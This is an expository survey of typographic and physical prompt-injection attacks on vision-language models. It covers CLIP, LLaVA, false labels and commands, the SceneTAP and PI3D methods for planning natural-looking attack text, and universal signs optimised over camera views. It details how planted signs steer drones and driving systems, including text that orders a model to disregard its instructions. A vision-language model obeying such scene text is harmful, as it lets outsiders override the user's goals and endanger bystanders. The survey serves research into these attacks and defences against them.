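# Misleading Text in Physical Scenes: Attacks on Vision-Language Models and Their Robustness to Viewpoint and Lighting

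## How vision-language models read words in a scene

A typographic attack is readable text that someone places in an image, or in front of a camera, to make an AI model misinterpret what is there. The target is usually a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text as input and produces text, a label or a choice of action. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, and researchers have built them into drones, driving systems and household robots. In all these settings, the camera picks up shop signs, labels, posters and screens, and the model can read much of the text on them. This is useful because much of what people want to know about a street is written there, but it also lets anyone who can put up a sign add text to the model's input.

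*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook, divides vision-language models into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called vectors. A language model handles text and generates the answer. A connecting mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors. Misleading words in a scene can do harm in the encoder, where they change the vectors, and again in the language model, which processes them together with the user's question. The effect in the encoder is easiest to follow in CLIP, because CLIP has few other parts.

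### Matching a picture with captions

CLIP scores how well a picture and a piece of text go together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, after training it on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to move each picture's vector closer to that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in that step.

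CLIP learned to read text in images without anyone setting out to teach it. Radford and colleagues list this skill, optical character recognition (OCR), among those it acquired in training. Photographs on the web are full of writing that often relates to the caption, so an encoder that responds to written words will presumably do better at matching images to captions.

To classify a picture, a user writes one candidate caption for each category, often from a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each caption's vector. For two vectors u and v,

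cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The caption with the highest value wins.

A written word can change which caption best matches a photograph. In an invented example, suppose that the vectors have only two entries (real ones have hundreds). The caption "a photo of a teapot" has the vector (1, 0), and "a photo of a guitar" has (0, 1). A photograph of a plain teapot has the vector (3, 1). If somebody sticks a note with the word "guitar" on the teapot, the encoder's response to the word adds 3 to the second entry, giving (3, 4).

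| Picture | Image vector | Cosine with "teapot" | Cosine with "guitar" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain teapot | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 | Teapot |
| Teapot with note | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | Guitar |

The teapot entry is still 3, but the word has added a larger amount in another direction, and the rule depends only on which score is highest.

CLIP usually outputs probabilities instead of cosines. It divides each cosine s by a number τ, the temperature, and then applies the softmax function. Caption k receives exp(s_k/τ) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/τ) over all the captions. With τ = 0.1, the teapot caption receives 99.8% for the plain teapot, and the guitar caption receives 88% for the teapot with the note. Low temperatures magnify small gaps between cosines, so a high probability may reflect only a slight difference in direction. Radford and colleagues started training at 0.07 and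 let the temperature fall as low as 0.01, where a cosine gap of 0.03 gives odds of about 20 to 1.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same switch in *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs in which a handwritten note with an unrelated word sits next to an object. For a clock beside the word "taxi", the scores are 12.4% for "clock" and 87.6% for "taxi". In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) describe the mechanism as a competition for the final score between the visual evidence and the text-like features that visible text activates in the encoder. Other researchers have traced much of this effect to a small set of attention heads, components deep inside CLIP's image encoder.

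### From image features to a written answer

CLIP can only rank captions that somebody has supplied. A larger vision-language model writes its own answer, and LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows in a simple form how it gets from pixels to sentences. LLaVA starts with a CLIP encoder, which cuts the picture into a grid of small squares and produces a vector Z for each. It multiplies these by a matrix W, whose values come from training:

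H = W · Z.

The resulting vectors H, called visual tokens, have the same number of entries as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA puts them into one sequence with the user's question. The language model then generates the answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far.

Liu, Li and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned pictures, which aligned the image vectors with the language model's word vectors. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about pictures. They randomized whether the picture or the question came first in the opening turn of each conversation.

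Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of signs that mislead drones and vehicles, write the general scheme as

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) ).

Here f_v is the vision encoder applied to the image I, f_t converts the text prompt p, and the language model f_l combines their outputs to produce y. The formula also covers designs that use extra layers to connect the vision encoder to the language model, where LLaVA uses a single matrix.

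A word on a wall enters through f_v and a word from the user enters through f_t, but both then become inputs to the same language model, f_l. The language model has some means of telling them apart, since in LLaVA the visual tokens occupy their own stretch of the sequence. But nothing in the formula limits what the model may do with wording it recovers from the visual tokens. Whether it treats a sentence on a poster as a fact about the poster, a fact about the world or an instruction depends on what it learned in training. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that a model may process any text in view as a meaningful command without checking where it came from.

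Many large vision-language models still use CLIP-trained encoders, as *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) points out, so the encoder's weakness partly carries over to them. Westerhoff and colleagues gave CLIP-type models a choice between two captions, one with the object and one with the attack word, and gave larger models the same choice as a two-option question. One of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-L-14-336, picked the object in 34% of the photographs with attack words. Three LLaVA models with the same encoder picked it in 58% (7 billion parameters), 58% (13 billion) and 85% (34 billion). The comparison with bare CLIP is rough because the two tests differ in form. The three LLaVA models share an encoder, however, and the one with the largest language model picked the object most often by a wide margin.

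Text in a scene affects a model's answer more when it is relevant to the question. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaced the attack text in 1,810 image-question pairs with text that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question and either consistent or inconsistent with the image, then tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Irrelevant text had little influence, whether or not it was consistent with the image. When the text was relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower if it was inconsistent with the image than if it was consistent. An attacker who cannot guess the question is therefore at a disadvantage, at least when using text that misdescribes the scene.

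### The apple and the iPod

The attack is almost as old as CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. On 4 March, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of individual units in CLIP's image encoder. Some of these units respond to one idea in several forms. OpenAI's announcement of the study describes a "Spider-Man" unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. If one unit responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name should have some of the same effect on the model as showing the thing. Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read, proposed an attack based on this, and Chelsea Voss ran the investigation.

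Goh and colleagues deliberately mislabelled common objects. In the best-known picture, an apple carries a handwritten note reading "iPod", and CLIP classified it as an iPod, The Decoder reported. To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers digitally pasted words at eight fixed positions onto 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In one example, CLIP's top category for a chihuahua was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, but adding the word "pizza" lowered that score to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%. Across the 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" made "waste container" the top category in 95.4% of cases, "shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2%, and three dollar signs in a row produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The text altered only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The words came from a search for effective ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how an arbitrary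 word would perform.

The apple result does not show that the encoder lost the information about the fruit. CLIP had to choose one entry from a fixed list that had none for an apple with a note on it, so a high score for "iPod" shows only that the word outweighed the fruit under that rule. The teapot arithmetic shows how a word can outweigh an object without reducing the object's own contribution.

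Goh and colleagues expected the attack to work only on models with multimodal neurons like these. Many more such models now exist. Across the 99 CLIP-type models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested, the handwritten notes cut accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The loss varies widely between models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a larger model that generates its answers as text, lost less than 3 points on the same photographs.

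### False labels and false commands

The note on the apple is a false label, attack text that misnames or misdescribes something in the scene. A false command is attack text that directs the model to do or answer something. Researchers also call it physical or environmental prompt injection. Lu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between image text that a model treats as evidence and text that it treats as an instruction.

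Labels and commands differ in what would make the model right to rely on them. A false label would be good evidence if the facts were different, as the note would be if the object really were an iPod. A command is neither true nor false, so it would need authority instead. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this failure as letting part of the environment take control, which can happen even when the camera works perfectly. They add that a sentence can be harmless in itself and still lack the authority to override the user's goal.

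A false label can have the same effect as an order. Burbano and colleagues study a drone that must make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one, where an attacker has put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the crowded roof. The sign is a false label because it describes the crowded roof as safe, but the drone is only deciding which roof is safe, so believing the sign is enough to make it land there. Burbano and colleagues are concerned with where the vehicle ends up, so they treat any text that steers it as command hijacking, whatever its grammar. The difference between a label and an order still matters for defence. A system could refute "Safe to land" by checking the roof for people, but that check would not refute an order to land there.

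A brand name on a van usually identifies correctly whose van it is. If a thief paints the same name on another van to get past a camera at a gate, it becomes a false label, because whether a label is true depends on the object it is on. An accurate brand name can also mislead a model, for instance when the brand is also the name of an animal, but this is a model error rather than an attack.

Then there is the real stop sign that a lorry is carrying to a road crew. The sign is genuine, it has the form of a command, and a model that reads it has read it correctly. It simply does not apply to the cars behind. A car that brakes for it has made a mistake about authority, with no attacker involved. If somebody holds up the very same sign in order to stop traffic, it is a false command, although the sign is authentic. (A stop sign is also recognisable by its shape and colour, so the written word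 may be only part of the cause.)

A misleading advert that nobody meant as an attack is the easiest of these cases to classify, although it is also the hardest to keep out of the data. A billboard for a restaurant that closed last year can produce the same wrong answer as a planted sign, but it is not a typographic attack because the advertiser did not intend to make a model err. Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish security, which concerns deliberate adversaries, from safety, which also covers ordinary mistakes, and note that the physical outcome can be the same. Errors caused by such adverts should be counted among those that occur without an attack.

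Hostile text can also do harm without acting as a label or a command. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than necessary. The harm is the delay, and the final answer may still be correct.

Readable text also differs from two older ways of fooling image models. One is the imperceptible pixel attack, which changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of the desired category, adjusts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats until the classification flips. Stanislav Fort did this to CLIP in *Pixels still beat text*, a response to the iPod picture, and generally found it very easy. The attacker needs access to the model's internal values, and Burbano and colleagues note that such small changes often fail under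 real-world noise and variation.

An adversarial patch is a visible sticker with an abstract, computed pattern. It might make a model report a toaster where a person sees only a colourful blotch, and attacks on road signs have used similar patterns. The effect of these patterns on the model is unrelated to what a person would see in them. In a typographic attack, the model reads the same words that a passer-by would, so better reading is no protection in itself. The distinction between the two kinds of attack is not perfectly clean, because the look of the text also matters. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a one-word sign failed to influence a driving system that ran on GPT-4o, but the same word succeeded after a slight change of colours.

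### What the attacker knows

Success rates depend heavily on whether a study lets its attacker know the exact image the model will receive, the kind of scene, the user's question, and the model. An attacker who has the exact image can fit the text to it. SceneTAP, a method for planning text that looks natural in its surroundings, works this way. Someone who puts up a real sign can rarely do this, because they do not know where the camera will be when it captures the scene.

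There are standard terms for how much an attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal values, a black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture. But "black-box" covers a wide range. Burbano and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the target model in advance, observe its outputs and read its standing instructions, while Ling and colleagues use it for one who has at most the model's name and cannot test anything on the deployed system.

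Ling and colleagues also distinguish attackers who know the user's question, or at least its meaning, from attackers who do not. They consider the second case the realistic one because people may ask their questions by private voice command. Iranmanesh and Liu assume an attacker between these two, who does not know what a household robot will have to fetch on a given day but can guess that it will be something like a cup or a bottle.

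| Study | Exact image | Kind of scene | User's question | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | No, only sample images | Yes | Task and standing instructions | Can query it, no weights |
| Ling and colleagues | No | Yes | No, in the main setting | Name at most |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | No | Yes | Likely kinds of object | No access to the robot's software |

### Attack success rate and no-attack rate

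The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion for success. For Burbano and colleagues, a trial succeeds when the model's output is the attacker's target, so with n images

attack success rate = (number of images with the sign for which the output is the target) / n.

The no-attack rate uses the same criterion for scenes without the attack text. It is often above zero because models make mistakes even without an attack, and the same model can give different answers to the same image and question on different runs.

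The driving test in the study by Burbano and colleagues shows why a reader needs both numbers. The correct action for a car at a crossing with pedestrians on it is to brake, and the attacker wants the car to move. These are the results on images that had played no part in designing the sign:

| Model | Without the sign | With the sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.92% | 79.84 points |
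| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.08% | 51.25% | 18.17 points |

InternVL's attack success rate of about half overstates the sign's effect, because the model also chose the attacker's action in a third of the cases with no sign in view. If the sign never prevented an error that would have happened without it, it changed the outcome in about 18 of every 100 trials. That is 27% of the trials in which InternVL would not otherwise have chosen the attacker's action. The same calculation gives 82% for GPT-4o. InternVL's two rates each have a spread of 15 to 16 points either way, so the 18-point difference between them is uncertain.

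Other studies address the problem by restricting which trials they count. Goh and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if CLIP had already put the picture in the attack category before the text was added. Iranmanesh and Liu began with 1,199 simulated household tasks, of which their robot could complete only a small fraction even without interference, and kept the 59 in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of those. This selection excludes the robot's own errors, but the percentage does not show how the sticker would affect the other 1,140 tasks.

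For the control images in *SCAM*, Westerhoff and colleagues covered the handwriting with the colour of the note but left the note in the picture. This is a stricter control than removing the sign, because any difference comes from the words rather than the paper. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 chose the attack word in 0.8% of photographs with the handwriting covered and 66% with it visible.

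## Planning text that fits the scene

The note on the apple looked out of place. That hardly matters in a laboratory, but an attacker who needs a sign to stay up in public has a reason to make it look ordinary. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to choose the wording and position of text that fits the scene. Some methods then use an image generator to draw the letters to match the surroundings.

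### What scene coherence means

Text is scene-coherent when its wording, surface, perspective and lighting all look natural in its surroundings. For example, a market stall might have a crate of oranges and a row of small cards chalked in the same handwriting. A card on the crate that reads "Grapefruit" would meet all four conditions, because fruit sellers write fruit names on cards, the letters tilt with the card, and the awning's shadow falls across both the letters and the fruit. A street name on the same card would fail on wording, and "Grapefruit" in flat white letters hanging over the crate would fail on surface, perspective and lighting.

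This definition covers only how a picture looks. Coherent text can still be noticed, and the stallholder and many customers would spot the "Grapefruit" card at once. It can also be physically impossible to produce. An image editor can add letters carved into the kerb, with convincing shadows, that no attacker could carve unobserved. Coherent text can also be useless as an attack. A card with "Fresh today" suits the stall, but nothing on it would lead a model to misname the fruit. Text can also be effective without being coherent, as the note on the apple was.

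Image datasets often don't distinguish text that looks natural in a picture from text that someone could physically build. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adds seven kinds of text to ImageNet photographs. Street signs, billboards, neon signs and engraved metal plates exist on real streets, but comic speech balloons and watermarks could appear there only as pictures. Results on such a dataset can show how a model handles varied lettering, but they are weak evidence about what an attacker could put in front of a camera.

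### How SceneTAP plans an attack

Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, automated the planning of scene-coherent text, and presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Their starting point is a photograph I and a question Q about it. If F is the vision-language model under attack, F(I, Q) is its answer. The attacker chooses a text T and a location L, and a rendering program R draws the text into the photograph. In simplified notation, the altered photograph is

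I′ = R(I, T, L),

and the attack works if F(I′, Q) is wrong. The attacker also wants I′ to pass for an ordinary photograph, which is harder to put in a formula. The photograph and the question are both fixed before the planning starts. In the example of the stall, the attacker has the very picture of the oranges that the model will see and knows that somebody will ask what fruit is in the crate.

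A vision-language model does the planning, using instructions and no task-specific training. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2025) print the instructions in the supplement to the conference version. The planner first studies the image, focusing on whatever bears directly on the question, and then chooses a wrong answer that would be plausible for this picture. For the oranges, "grapefruit" is a better choice than "bicycle", because a grapefruit looks similar and could well be on sale there.

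The planner next chooses where to put the text. Segmentation software divides the photograph into regions that roughly follow the objects in it, such as the crate, the card, the awning and the pavement, and the planner picks a region where writing could plausibly appear. Choosing a region is presumably easier for a language model than giving exact pixel coordinates, and it keeps the text from straddling two objects. The planner then reviews and revises its plan before any text is drawn.

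The text is drawn by a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. Cao and colleagues use it to redraw only the chosen region of the photograph. Because the model uses the surrounding pixels as input, it can give the letters a colour, slant and shading that suit the scene. Goh and colleagues pasted words onto pictures in 2021 without these adjustments.

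SceneTAP needs no access to the target model's weights, so Ling and colleagues, who developed a later method, class it as a black-box attack. They also class it as dependent on the user's question, which is a serious limit because an attacker can rarely know the question in advance.

### Which words, and where

Before building the planner, Cao and colleagues ran two preliminary studies. For the first they took 100 pairs of an image and a question and compared four kinds of text, according to whether the text was relevant to the question and whether it was relevant to the scene. With the oranges and the question "What is in the crate?", the four kinds might look like this (the words are invented):

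| | Relevant to the question | Irrelevant to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the scene | "Grapefruit" | "Cash only" |
| Irrelevant to the scene | "Roof tiles" | "Platform 9" |

The finished planner aims for the top left cell, which requires text to be relevant to both the question and the scene. Relevance to the question gives the text a chance of changing the answer, which is consistent with the finding by Lu and colleagues that irrelevant text had little influence on two later models. Relevance to the scene may also help influence the model, if an absurd label is easier to dismiss, but its more obvious use is to avoid making people suspicious.

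Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly separates the effect of attack text's meaning from that of its appearance. They sampled 600 attacked image-question pairs, 200 of them from SceneTAP, and altered only the region with the inserted text. Five of the alterations kept the words but changed their appearance, through blur, lower contrast, a different font, rotation or smaller size. Another five changed or removed the meaning, for example by swapping "pen" for the vaguer "object", scrambling the characters or painting over the text. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision then answered the same questions. Lu and colleagues concluded that the attacks worked mainly through the meaning of the text.

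If that holds more widely, a model is misled mostly because it reads the word, and carefully matching the font and shadow adds little. Appearance still matters to some extent. In the driving example from Burbano and colleagues, a one-word sign worked only after a slight change of colours. Both models in Lu and colleagues' experiment were also fairly small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

In the second preliminary study, Cao and colleagues used two images to map how a text's effect depended on its position. Two images are enough to show that position can matter, but not to establish which positions are generally best. Position should matter for false labels anyway, since "Grapefruit" is false on the crate of oranges but may be true on the next crate.

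Ling and colleagues studied where to place text without reference to any question. They fed a series of camera frames to CLIP, recorded how much weight its last layer gave to each image patch, and averaged these attention values over time. In simulated scenes, text tended to succeed more often in patches with high attention. They then put one container with the same text at three places in a real scene. The attack success rate was 70% at one, 82% at another and 87% at the third, where attention was greatest. The 17-point gap would help an attacker, but it comes from a single scene, and the attack worked in most trials even at the worst place. Because these texts were commands, they also did not have to be near the object a question was about.

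The object that carries the text made a larger difference for some models. Ling and colleagues tried a paper bag, a book, a screen and a sheet of paper on a wall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the text in 98% of trials with the bag and 43% with the sheet on the wall. One of the Gemini 1 models followed it in 98% of trials regardless of the object. A sheet on a wall is a very ordinary place for writing, so the most natural surface does not always work best.

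### How often SceneTAP changed the answer

The table below compares SceneTAP's published averages with the corresponding no-attack rates. The last column assumes, as in the driving test calculation, that the text never corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong.

| Test | Without the text | With the text | Difference | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | 12.36% | 44.32% | 31.96 points | 36% |
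| Open questions | 47.19% | 62.10% | 14.91 points | 28% |
| GPT-4o, average | 15.83% | 33.79% | 17.96 points | 21% |

The attack's effect is clearest on two-choice questions. Text designed to look unremarkable raised the average error rate from about one in eight to within six percentage points of the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 62.10% rate for open questions is higher, but it is much weaker evidence because nearly half of the open answers already counted as failures with no attack text in the picture. That baseline is about three quarters of the final rate. The attack text added less than half as many errors on open questions as on two-choice questions.

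Cao and colleagues report these numbers slightly inconsistently. The no-attack rates for open questions in their table average about 45.7%, but their text gives 47.19%. One model, MiniGPT-v2, has the same success rates in two columns, which may be a copying error. Neither inconsistency changes the direction of the results, but both are reasons not to rely on the decimal places.

Results against GPT-4o also varied a good deal around the average. In object recognition, SceneTAP succeeded in only 7.8% of cases, which fits with GPT-4o's small loss of accuracy on the handwritten notes in *SCAM*. GPT-4o seems to have been able to name objects fairly reliably with a wrong word in view, however well the word blended in.

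Cao and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of their method to see what each contributes, and published the rates as a chart. A later study of planned placement gives numerical results for a similar comparison, which are covered below in the discussion of three-dimensional scenes.

### A score that is mostly naturalness

Cao and colleagues wanted to reward attacks that work and also look natural, so they combined the two into a single score. ChatGPT-4o marked each altered picture for naturalness against ten criteria, giving a mark N out of 10. With the attack success rate A as a percentage, the combined score is

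(A + 10N) / 2.

For GPT-4o on object recognition, A was 7.8 and N was 4.72. With N multiplied by 10, the score is (7.8 + 47.2)/2 = 27.5. Naturalness accounts for 23.6 of those points, or 86%, so an attack that failed on every picture would still score 23.6 if its naturalness marks stayed the same.

The formula treats one mark of naturalness as equal to 10 percentage points of success. A sign that never misled the model but got full marks for naturalness would score 50, nearly twice as much as the attack in the example, and so would a crude sign that always worked but got no marks for naturalness. A reader who sees only the combined score cannot tell these apart, and a method can rank higher by making its signs look more natural without misleading the model any more often. Separately, the two parts show that the attack in the example rarely worked and that its pictures got less than half marks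 for naturalness.

The marks have another weakness, which is that ChatGPT-4o gave them and no people did. It is a reasonable tool for sorting thousands of pictures, and it can presumably spot letters that float in mid-air. But it was also one of the models under attack, and whether a shopper or a security guard would find a sign odd needs to be tested on people. Iranmanesh and Liu later described SceneTAP's text as "visually natural to human observers", which SceneTAP's evaluation did not test.

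### Four cases on paper

In four cases, Cao and colleagues printed the planned text, put it in the real scene and photographed the scene again. The new photographs misled models including ChatGPT-4o, which shows that the attack can still work after the text is printed and photographed. The first experiment could not show this, because a model's error might have depended on details of the generated pixels that a printer and a camera would have destroyed.

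Four cases are too few to establish a success rate. Even if the four scenes had been chosen at random and the attack had worked in all of them, that result would occur about one time in twenty with a true success rate of 47%. These cases also did not test how changes in camera angle or lighting affect the attack, which later studies measured for other kinds of sign.

Scene-coherent text particularly needs those tests because the diffusion model matches the letters to one photograph. If it paints a soft shadow on the left of the text because the window was on the right, that shadow stays on the left of the printed copy when a lamp is turned on in the evening. The text may still be readable, and so may still mislead a vision-language model, but it no longer matches the lighting around it. Burbano and colleagues later compared SceneTAP with signs designed to work across many images.

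### Placing an object in a three-dimensional scene

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, started from the object that carries the text. Their method, PI3D, puts a whiteboard, note or billboard with a false command into a scene and searches for a good pose, meaning the three numbers that fix its position and the three that fix its orientation. For each pose the planner computes

J = Y − λV.

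Y is 1 if the model gives the output the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. V is a penalty for implausibility, equal to 1 − s/100, where s is a plausibility score from 0 to 100 that a second model, the critic, gives the placement. The score depends on factors such as whether the object is supported, whether its angle is realistic and whether its shading matches the light.

Li and Chen set λ to 0.3, which makes this score behave very differently from SceneTAP's. A board that works scores 0.7 even with a plausibility mark of 0, while a board that fails scores 0 even with a perfect mark. In poses that the critic has checked, plausibility therefore only decides between boards that both work or both fail. Li and Chen also report success and plausibility separately and use different models to guide the placement and to judge the result.

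Each check takes time, so the planner keeps a memory of poses it has already tried. It gives each earlier pose a weight of exp(−(d/0.3)² − (a/30)²), where d is the distance from the new pose in metres and a is the difference in angle in degrees. An earlier pose 0.3 metres away has a weight of 0.37 if it faces the same way as the new one, and 0.14 if the angles differ by 30 degrees. When the weights of all earlier poses add up to less than 0.2, the planner treats the new pose as unfamiliar and has the critic check it. Otherwise it estimates the result from the earlier ones. The memory cut the average time per candidate by 28 to 30%.

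The table below compares the planner with simpler ones to show what planning contributes. It shows averages over a virtual office, home and suburban street, with the camera following a robot-like route. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average plausibility mark.

| How the planner chose the pose | GPT-5 as critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as critic, GPT-4o-mini as judge |
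|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 32.5%, 43.2 | 51.8%, 48.6 |
| Best of four random plausible poses | 41.0%, 46.7 | 56.1%, 51.0 |
| Up to four rounds of improving plausibility | 48.2%, 52.0 | 61.7%, 56.5 |
| PI3D | 61.5%, 71.1 | 63.4%, 51.9 |

With GPT-5 as the critic, better planning nearly doubled the success rate and made the placements more plausible. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, simpler methods had already achieved most of the gain in success, and PI3D added the last 1.7 points while plausibility fell by 4.6 points. A single combined score would have hidden that success and plausibility rose together in one case but not in the other.

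PI3D's plausibility score captures only part of scene coherence, because it depends on the object's pose and ignores the wording. Li and Chen used text that openly tells the model to disregard its instructions and misdescribe the room. A whiteboard with such a message can hang straight on a sensible wall, in the right light, and get the top score, even though anyone who reads it can see that something is wrong.

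The same is true of the method by Ling and colleagues. They put the text on an everyday object that suits the place and rule out locations that an attacker could not reach, such as the sky, or could not lawfully use, such as the middle of a road. These rules deal with physical possibility more directly than SceneTAP does. But as with SceneTAP, the wording does not fit the scene even though the surface does, because the text addresses the AI system by name and gives it an order, which people do not expect to find on a paper bag.

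In exchange, these methods depend less on the user's question. Ling and colleagues compared their attack with SceneTAP and two other typographic methods, both when the attacker knew the question and when the attacker did not. Their attack had the highest success rate on all three models, and the others lost much of their effect on questions they had not been designed for. This is expected, since a false label about fruit would not help an attacker when the question is about the way to the station. A command to give a fixed reply can apply to any question, but it is harder to disguise as ordinary writing.

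Li and Chen also went further than SceneTAP in real rooms and streets. A person placed the object where a language model described, and the attack succeeded on 55.8% of 216 frames with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some frames were digitally altered copies of others, so there were fewer than 216 independent scenes.

### Drawing text with newer image editors

The rendering step has become easier since SceneTAP. Researchers can now describe the text they want to an image editor instead of combining segmentation with a specialised diffusion model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* uses the editor Qwen-Image-Edit this way to test a defence, adding realistic, contextually fitting text to a set of ImageNet photographs.

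Such edits change more of the picture than pasted words do. On average they visibly altered 16.3% of the pixels, with a median of 11.5%, compared with the 7 to 8% that Goh and colleagues altered by pasting. Text that fits a scene needs something to be written on, so the editor may have to draw a plate or a billboard as well as the letters. If a model fails on the edited picture, the new billboard may be part of the cause, by covering the object or drawing attention away from it. Separating the billboard's effect from the word's would require a control like the one in *SCAM*, with the same billboard left blank.

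### Whether people would notice

Several of these studies describe their attacks as natural, inconspicuous or stealthy, and two involved human participants. Li and Chen had twelve people rate 270 images from 1 (completely artificial) to 7 (perfectly realistic). PI3D's placements averaged 4.63, compared with 3.70 for those from a single proposal and 3.89 for those made by repeatedly improving plausibility. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so planning made the images look more realistic, but the best average is only a little above the middle of the scale, and the ratings varied widely around it.

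Those participants were also looking at pictures to judge their realism, so their ratings don't measure whether someone walking through an office would notice a sign. That person might miss a sign that looks quite artificial in a rating task, or notice an entirely realistic one because of its wording.

Ling and colleagues had ten volunteers rate the text's readability from 1 to 5. It scored 5 when viewed straight on at close range. The ratings help explain when the attack works, but they don't support the claim that it is stealthy. If anything, people who can easily read an order to a machine can also recognise it and take it down.

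To test whether people notice attack text, a study would show one group scenes with the text and another group scenes without it, give both groups an ordinary task, and count how many people in each mention anything suspicious. The second group is needed because people also find harmless signs odd. None of the methods described here has been tested this way, so their success rates measure only the effect on models, and how long the signs would stay up is unknown.

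A model's ratings are a doubtful substitute for people's, because models and people can see different things in the same lettering. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which one text in sharp outlines lies over another in soft shading. Ten people, working in pairs on separate parts of the set, read both texts completely in 96% of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right in at most 1% of cases, even when told how to find it. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text almost perfectly. A model that misses writing people can see may also misjudge what would look out of place to them, although the experiment tested whether the text could be read, not whether it seemed suspicious,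 and its overlaid letters look nothing like a market card.

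## One sign for many camera views and unknown questions

SceneTAP fits its text to one photograph and one question, but someone who puts up a sign beside a road controls neither. An approaching car may photograph the sign from 40 metres and again from 8, with a bus hiding half of it in between. The next car may come in another lane at dusk. If the system behind the camera answers people's questions, one person may ask about the crossing and the next about a bakery. A high success rate on the image used to design the sign is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a street. Later methods try to account for this by choosing the sign that works best on average over many images, many questions or both.

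### What the two averages demand

Let s be a sign, meaning its wording and its look together, and let R(I, s) be the image I with the sign in it. F is the model and Q the question. A is 1 if the model's answer is the one the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. A sign for one image only has to make A(F(R(I, s), Q)) equal to 1. A universal sign has to work across many images of a kind of scene, so with n images the attacker looks for the sign with the highest value of

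(1/n) Σᵢ A(F(R(Iᵢ, s), Q)).

Burbano and colleagues search for signs in this way. The average favours letters that the model can read at many sizes and slants, and colours that stand out against many backgrounds. It also penalises wording that depends on the camera's position. In the drone landing task, for example, the model has to name the left or right roof. A sign that said "left" could help the attacker only when the crowded roof was on the left of the picture, while "Safe to land" makes sense from any side.

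Using many images also makes the attacker less likely to mistake a lucky sign for a reliable one. Suppose a mediocre sign works on 40% of views. If it is tested on one image, it has a 40% chance of a perfect score, which would make it look as good as a sign that always works. Its chance of a perfect score on ten independent views is about one in 10,000.

The average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A rate of 50% could mean that the sign works half the time from every viewpoint, or that it always works from one side of the street and never from the other. These are very different risks for a drone that chooses a roof once.

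Li and Chen tested their text-bearing objects over many views, although their planner scored each pose from a single frame and so did not optimise for success along a whole route. They moved a virtual camera along straight-line routes, with 50 stops and eight directions at each stop, and along freely walked routes of 400 frames. For each pair of models, the average success rates on the two kinds of route differed by at most four percentage points.

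If the attacker does not know the question either, the sign has to work for m likely questions as well:

(1/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ A(F(R(Iᵢ, s), Qⱼ)).

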